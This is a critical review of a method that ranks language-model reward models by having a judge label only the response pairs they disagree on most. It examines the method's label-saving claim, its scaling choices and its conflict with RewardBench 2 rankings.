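Luo and colleagues propose Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition (PMDC), which aims to save labels by searching thousands of unlabelled response pairs for the few on which two reward models disagree most strongly. A judge then decides which reward model was right. The researchers claim that PMDC needs 95.5% fewer labels than judging every pair, and that it tests generalisation better than a fixed preference dataset does. The first claim depends on comparing PMDC with an unusually wasteful alternative, and the evidence for the second is weak.

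### From 10,000 response pairs to a ranking

The experiment starts with 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the pool of rewritten test questions. Five language models, drawn at random from the 20 available, answer each prompt. The five responses to each prompt form ten pairs, which gives 10,000 unlabelled response pairs in total.

Ten reward models then score all 5,000 responses. Because their raw scores aren't comparable, Luo and colleagues convert each model's scores to a scale from 0 to 1:

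scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The lowest and highest scores are those that this reward model gave across the whole dataset. If they are −10 and 30, a score of 10 becomes 0.5.

A reward model's margin on a response pair is its scaled score for the first response minus its scaled score for the second. For reward models A and B,

discrepancy = | A's margin − B's margin |

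For each matchup of two reward models, the computer selects the k response pairs on which the two models disagree most. By default, k is 10, so the 45 matchups among ten reward models give 450 cases.

The top row of this table has real scores for two answers to a question about the light hot metals emit. The other two rows are invented.

| Response pair | ArmoRM's scaled scores | ArmoRM's margin | Skywork-V2-3B's scaled scores | Skywork-V2-3B's margin | Discrepancy |
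|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot metals | 0.021, 0.694 | −0.673 | 0.389, 0.292 | 0.097 | 0.770 |
| Invented pair 1 | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Invented pair 2 | 0.55, 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30, 0.45 | −0.15 | 0.30 |

When k is 1, the computer selects the hot metals pair. ArmoRM strongly prefers the second answer and Skywork-V2-3B slightly prefers the first. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the second answer, so ArmoRM gets a point.

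When k is 2, the computer adds invented pair 1. Both models prefer the same response there, so the label is wasted. The computer leaves out invented pair 2, on which the models disagree, because its discrepancy is too small. The formula selects pairs on which the models differ in strength of preference, which usually, but not always, means that they prefer opposite responses.

The points go into a table of wins with a row and a column for each reward model. Luo and colleagues turn this table into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which here gives a strength to each reward model rather than a score to each response. The top two models have strengths of 2.488 and 1.271, so the first should win about 77% of the cases on which only one of them is right.

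### Where the idea comes from

Vision researchers used this approach before machine learning researchers did. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) compares formulas that predict what people see. Its simplest example is the contrast between a square and its background. One formula takes the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the brightness of the background. A square of brightness 20 on a background of 10 has the same contrast as a square of 110 on a background of 100 under the difference formula, but ten times as much under the ratio formula. If people easily see which picture has more contrast, the difference formula is wrong.

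To compare two measures of image quality, Wang and Simoncelli had a computer alter a distorted photograph so that one measure stayed the same while the other rose or fell as far as possible. Five people then compared 200 pairs of these images. When the distortion was moderate or strong, they could more easily tell apart images with the same mean squared error, a simple pixel-by-pixel measure, than images with the same score on the other measure, so Wang and Simoncelli judged the other measure to be better. They cautioned that the method can disprove a model but can't prove one right, and that it should complement ordinary testing.

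Later researchers selected existing cases instead of creating new ones. *Group MAD Competition*, by Ma et al., compared 16 measures of image quality using cases from a database of 94,880 distorted photographs. Wang and colleagues extended the idea to image classifiers in 2020. They chose 30 photographs for each pair of classifiers from 168,000 unlabelled ones, or 1,650 for 11 classifiers. The resulting ranking of the classifiers had a rank correlation of 0.89 with their accuracy on ImageNet.

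Feng and colleagues then applied the method to language models. Using ten selected prompts per pair of models, they ranked seven models on maths questions in nearly the same order as accuracy on the full GSM8K test. Only the two worst models, with 13.5% and 11.3% accuracy, swapped places. Across all four subject areas, their ranking of eight language models had the same top five, in the same order, as Chatbot Arena. These checks are the best evidence that a few extreme cases can reproduce a ranking based on many ordinary ones.

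Luo and colleagues left out Feng and colleagues' penalty on prompts that resemble those already selected. When Feng and colleagues selected ten writing prompts for one matchup without the penalty, four were about poetry. With it, nearly every prompt set a different task. PMDC only avoids selecting the same response pair twice. If one reward model gives a response an abnormally low score, pairing that response with any of the other four responses to the prompt can produce a large discrepancy, so the ten cases in a matchup could come from as few as three prompts.

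### What the competition found

The agreement rate is the share of a reward model's selected cases on which it preferred the same response as Claude Sonnet 4. The last column shows the RewardBench 2 scores that Malik and colleagues published for five of the ten models.

| Rank | Reward model | Strength | Agreement with judge | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2.488 | 91.6% | 75.8 |
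| 2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.271 | 74.8% | – |
| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 0.753 | 65.3% | – |
| 4 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 49.9% | 73.9 |
| 5 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.000 | 48.3% | – |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.185 | 44.1% | 73.1 |
| 7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.455 | 37.6% | 78.4 |
| 8 | Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | −0.507 | 36.7% | – |
| 9 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | −1.007 | 26.0% | – |
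| 10 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −1.059 | 24.9% | 84.1 |

Of the five reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score came last in the competition. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed datasets overestimate how well that model handles new and contentious cases. They also think the success of the two Gemma models shows that size and architecture matter.

The ranking was fairly stable. Luo and colleagues varied k from 2 to 100 and found that the order at k = 5 was already very close to the order at k = 100. In five runs with different prompts and language models, most reward models kept the same position or moved by one place. But this stability doesn't show that the ranking is right, because a method that kept selecting the same unusual kind of case would also produce a stable ranking.

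Luo and colleagues had two more model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4-Plus, judge 200 of the selected cases. Each pair of the three model judges agreed on 94.5 to 96% of them. Three natural language processing researchers judged the same cases, and the model judges matched the researchers' majority vote 92.5 to 94.5% of the time. With 200 cases, the 95% interval around 94.5% runs from about 90% to 97% (calculated here).

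That is surprisingly high, given that two people agreed on only 60 to 80% of ordinary response pairs in the small study by Banerjee and colleagues. A majority of three is more reliable than one person, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The selected cases seem clear to people even though reward models disagree about them, perhaps because a very large discrepancy usually means that one model has made a bad mistake. If so, each label in PMDC is more reliable than a label on a typical discordant pair.

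The judge's instructions don't allow ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small GPT models often changed their verdicts when they had to choose repeatedly between responses that they scored almost equally. Such near-ties would add random points to the table of wins, but the high agreement between judges suggests that there were few of them among the 200 cases.

### The saving of 95.5%

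The saving comes from comparing the 450 selected cases with all 10,000 response pairs. Both numbers are correct, but they pay for different things.

If people label all 10,000 pairs, those labels can serve to score any number of reward models. In PMDC, each new reward model needs k new cases against every existing one, so an eleventh model would require another 100 judgements. With k at 10, the total passes 10,000 at 46 reward models. With k at 100, it does so at 15. (Some matchups will select the same response pairs, so the number of different labels grows somewhat more slowly and can't exceed 10,000.)

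The main table probably rests on 4,500 labels, a saving of 55%, which means it used k = 100 and not the default of k = 10. Each reward model takes part in nine matchups, which gives 90 cases at k = 10. Agreement on 82 of them would be 91.1% and on 83 it would be 92.2%, so the top model's published rate of 91.6% is impossible at k = 10. Nine of the ten published rates don't fit 90 cases, but all ten fit 900, the number at k = 100. Luo and colleagues also say that they later trained a reward model on 4,500 labelled cases from PMDC, which is exactly the number that 45 matchups would produce at k = 100. The default of k = 10 may still be enough, since the order changed little between k = 5 and k = 100.

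Labelling all 10,000 pairs would also be excessive. The earlier comparison of two reward models three points apart needed only about 1,300 random pairs, or 195 chosen at random from those on which the models disagreed.

A fairer test would compare all ten reward models on the same 450 randomly sampled response pairs. Luo and colleagues' random baseline instead drew ten separate pairs for each matchup. If two reward models disagree on 20% of pairs, only about two of those ten distinguish between them, so it isn't surprising that the rankings were unstable. At the same rate of disagreement, sharing the 450 pairs would give each matchup about 90 informative cases without requiring more labels. The experiment shows that PMDC beats random sampling with separate pairs for each matchup, but doesn't test whether it beats random sampling with shared pairs.

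Another useful baseline would have been ten random discordant pairs per matchup. Every label would then help compare the two models, as in PMDC, and any remaining difference would come from choosing the largest disagreements. Without that baseline, it's unclear how much of PMDC's stability comes from that choice and how much from avoiding cases on which the models agree.

Still, someone who wants to compare two or three reward models needs only 10 to 30 cases, and few people compare 46. Luo and colleagues list the quadratic growth in matchups as a limitation. Feng and colleagues suggest a remedy for long lists of language models that would also work here. A model judge first estimates the new model's rank, and people then compare it only with its nearest neighbours. With four neighbours and k at 10, a new reward model would need 40 human judgements, however long the list is.

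### What an agreement rate measures

Exactly one of two reward models is right on a discordant pair, so if every selected case is discordant, the agreement rates must average 50%, however good or bad the models are. The ten published rates average 49.9%. An agreement rate of 24.9% is well below the 50% expected from random guessing, but it doesn't mean that the reward model is wrong about three quarters of the response pairs it scores in use.

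Ten excellent reward models would therefore have the same average as ten terrible ones. The bottom model's 24.9% shows that it usually lost when it strongly disagreed with these nine rivals. It could have scored 80% against nine weaker ones.

The comparison of image classifiers was slightly more informative in this respect. Two classifiers that disagreed about a photograph could both be wrong, because there were many possible categories, or both be right, if it showed two objects. Wang and colleagues found that both were right on 32.9% of the selected images and both wrong on 13.6%, but they list as a limitation that the method can only compare models, not measure their absolute performance. A developer still needs labels on an ordinary sample to find out whether any of the ten reward models is good enough to use.

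Selecting disagreements also hides mistakes that all the reward models share. If all ten score a confident wrong answer higher than a hesitant right one, the discrepancy is small and nobody labels the pair. Wang and colleagues mention that two image classifiers gave the same wrong answer for 3,149 of 7,500 difficult photographs. Reward models may have a similar problem, because many of the leading ones share a base model or training data. PMDC is unlikely to find a failure to generalise that affects all of them, which is arguably the most important kind.

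### How the scaling affects the selection

The scaled margins depend on the range of each reward model's scores across all 1,000 prompts. That range is partly arbitrary, because each prompt's scores can include a different constant. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that the differences between prompts can be large. Six reward models each selected the top 30% of responses from a pool covering 378 prompts. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score left the order of responses to each prompt unchanged, but replaced 23 to 50% of the selected responses.

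Suppose reward models A and B each spread their scores for any one prompt over about four points. B's average score is the same for every prompt, so its total range is four. A's averages run from −10 to 10, so its total range is 24. Dividing by total range turns a four-point preference into a margin of 1.0 for B but only 0.17 for A. Almost all of the largest discrepancies will then be cases where B has a strong preference, regardless of A's preference. The selected cases will therefore test B's strongest preferences, and A's will hardly affect the selection.

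A single odd score can have the same effect. If A scores one garbled response so far below the others that its range doubles, all of its other margins are halved. This changes which cases the judge sees, even though A still ranks the responses in the same order. Dividing each reward model's margins by their typical size would avoid most of the problem.

### When the more accurate model loses

The most extreme disagreements between reward models may not be typical. Suppose, as in the earlier sample-size example, that A and B disagree on 1,500 of 10,000 response pairs and A is right on 900 of them. But A gives very low scores to good answers that contain a table. This flaw makes it wrong on 20 of the 1,500 pairs, which happen to be the 20 with the largest discrepancy.

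With k at 10, all ten cases come from those 20, and B wins 10–0. Ten discordant pairs drawn at random would go 6–4 to A on average. With k at 100, the sample would include those 20 and 80 more-typical disagreements, and B's expected lead would shrink to about 51–49. With k at 500, A would be expected to win by about 292 to 208.

Luo and colleagues' rankings changed little between k = 5 and k = 100, so a few unusual cases probably didn't determine them. But even 100 cases are only the most extreme 1% of the 10,000 pairs, and in a larger pool the same k would select an even smaller and more extreme share. The researchers present it as an advantage that the number of labels doesn't depend on the size of the pool, because the pool can then grow to cover more kinds of prompt. If the pool in the example were 100 times as large, it would contain about 2,000 pairs with the table problem, and even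 k = 1,000 would select only those pairs.

Extreme mistakes may deserve extra weight. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated model judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs but made their mistakes on different kinds of pairs. Judges that were mostly wrong about pairs far apart in quality produced much worse rankings than judges that were mostly wrong about close pairs. In their experiments with six small language models and two collections of texts, consistency on pairs far apart in quality had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking, compared with 0.25 for consistency on close pairs.

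This argument supports PMDC if the responses in its test cases differ greatly in quality. The high agreement between judges and researchers suggests that many do. But a large discrepancy only shows that the reward models differ, and the responses may still be almost equally good. In one of the five cases that Luo and colleagues print, the prompt asks for the most sensible ending to some advice about an aggressive cat. Both responses pick the same ending and give similar reasons. The judge, Claude, preferred one for its clearer structure and formatting, and the discrepancy was 0.60 (calculated from the printed scores). Luo and colleagues describe the losing reward model, which finished last overall, as biased against well-formatted content. An equally good description is that it gave formatting less weight than Claude did.

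Over-optimisation is a better reason to look at extremes. A competition that finds responses a reward model greatly overrates might predict the results of training better than average accuracy does. But A's flaw with tables is that it underrates good responses. This usually does less damage, yet A would still lose the competition because of it. The discrepancy can't be used to tell the two errors apart, because a large margin can come from overrating the worse response or underrating the better one.

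### Which ranking is right

PMDC and RewardBench 2 rank some reward models in nearly opposite orders, so at least one of the two rankings must be a poor guide to any particular use. Luo and colleagues suggest that PMDC is less sensitive to overfitting because its cases are new. This would explain the disagreement if the newer Skywork models, which did badly in PMDC, were overfitted to RewardBench 2.

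Other data don't fit that explanation well. Two of the newer Skywork models beat URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B and the older 8B Skywork model on RMGAP, the test of style preferences, but finished below both in PMDC. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested four of the ten models, or close versions of them, on responses that people had rated from 0 to 4. They calculated how many rating points a selection of responses loses because a reward model misorders the responses to a prompt, assuming the selection takes the best possible number from each prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B lost the least, 0.035 points, although PMDC ranked it below the other three, which lost between 0.037 and 0.044. These differences in loss are tiny.

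Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the winner in PMDC, produced one of the worst policies when Frick and colleagues trained with it, although it was the best at ranking whole chatbots on hard prompts. That ability may explain its success in PMDC, where every response pair comes from two different language models, so a reward model could win many cases by recognising the stronger chatbot's style. This is speculation, but running PMDC on responses from one policy could test it.

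The method does not require the pool that Luo and colleagues used. A developer could instead use real users' prompts and the current policy's responses, which would address the earlier objection to rewritten test questions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's stylistic preferences may affect the result, but people could replace the judge at modest cost. With either change, the most extreme cases would still not be typical of the pool.

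Luo and colleagues give further evidence that the selected cases are valuable. They trained a reward model based on ArmoRM and report that its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8% to 59.9% after further training on the 4,500 labelled cases.

| Area of RewardBench 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| Focus | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| Maths | 51.6% | 56.1% |
| Precise instructions | 36.6% | 38.1% |
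| Safety | 78.0% | 76.4% |
| Ties | 57.0% | 64.1% |
| Plain average, calculated here | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Overall, as published | 56.8% | 59.9% |

The published overall score before the extra training is the plain average of the scores in the six areas. The same average afterwards is 58.0%, so the gain appears to be 1.2 points instead of 3.1. If every prompt counted equally, the overall score would have fallen slightly, from 60.8% to 60.2%, because the two areas where scores fell contain about half of the prompts.

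Even a clear gain would show only that the labels are useful for training. There was no control trained on 4,500 random pairs labelled by the same judge, which might have helped just as much. Using RewardBench 2 to measure success is also odd when the paper's main argument is that such datasets can't assess generalisation faithfully.

Two reward models would be enough to test the PMDC and RewardBench 2 rankings directly. PMDC ranked Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B first and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B last, while RewardBench 2 puts the Llama model more than eight points ahead of the Gemma model. A developer could use each model to pick the best of 16 responses from the same policy, then train a policy with each, and have people compare the results on prompts from real users. With 500 prompts for each use, this would take about 1,000 human judgements, fewer than a quarter of the labels that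 the published ranking seems to have used.
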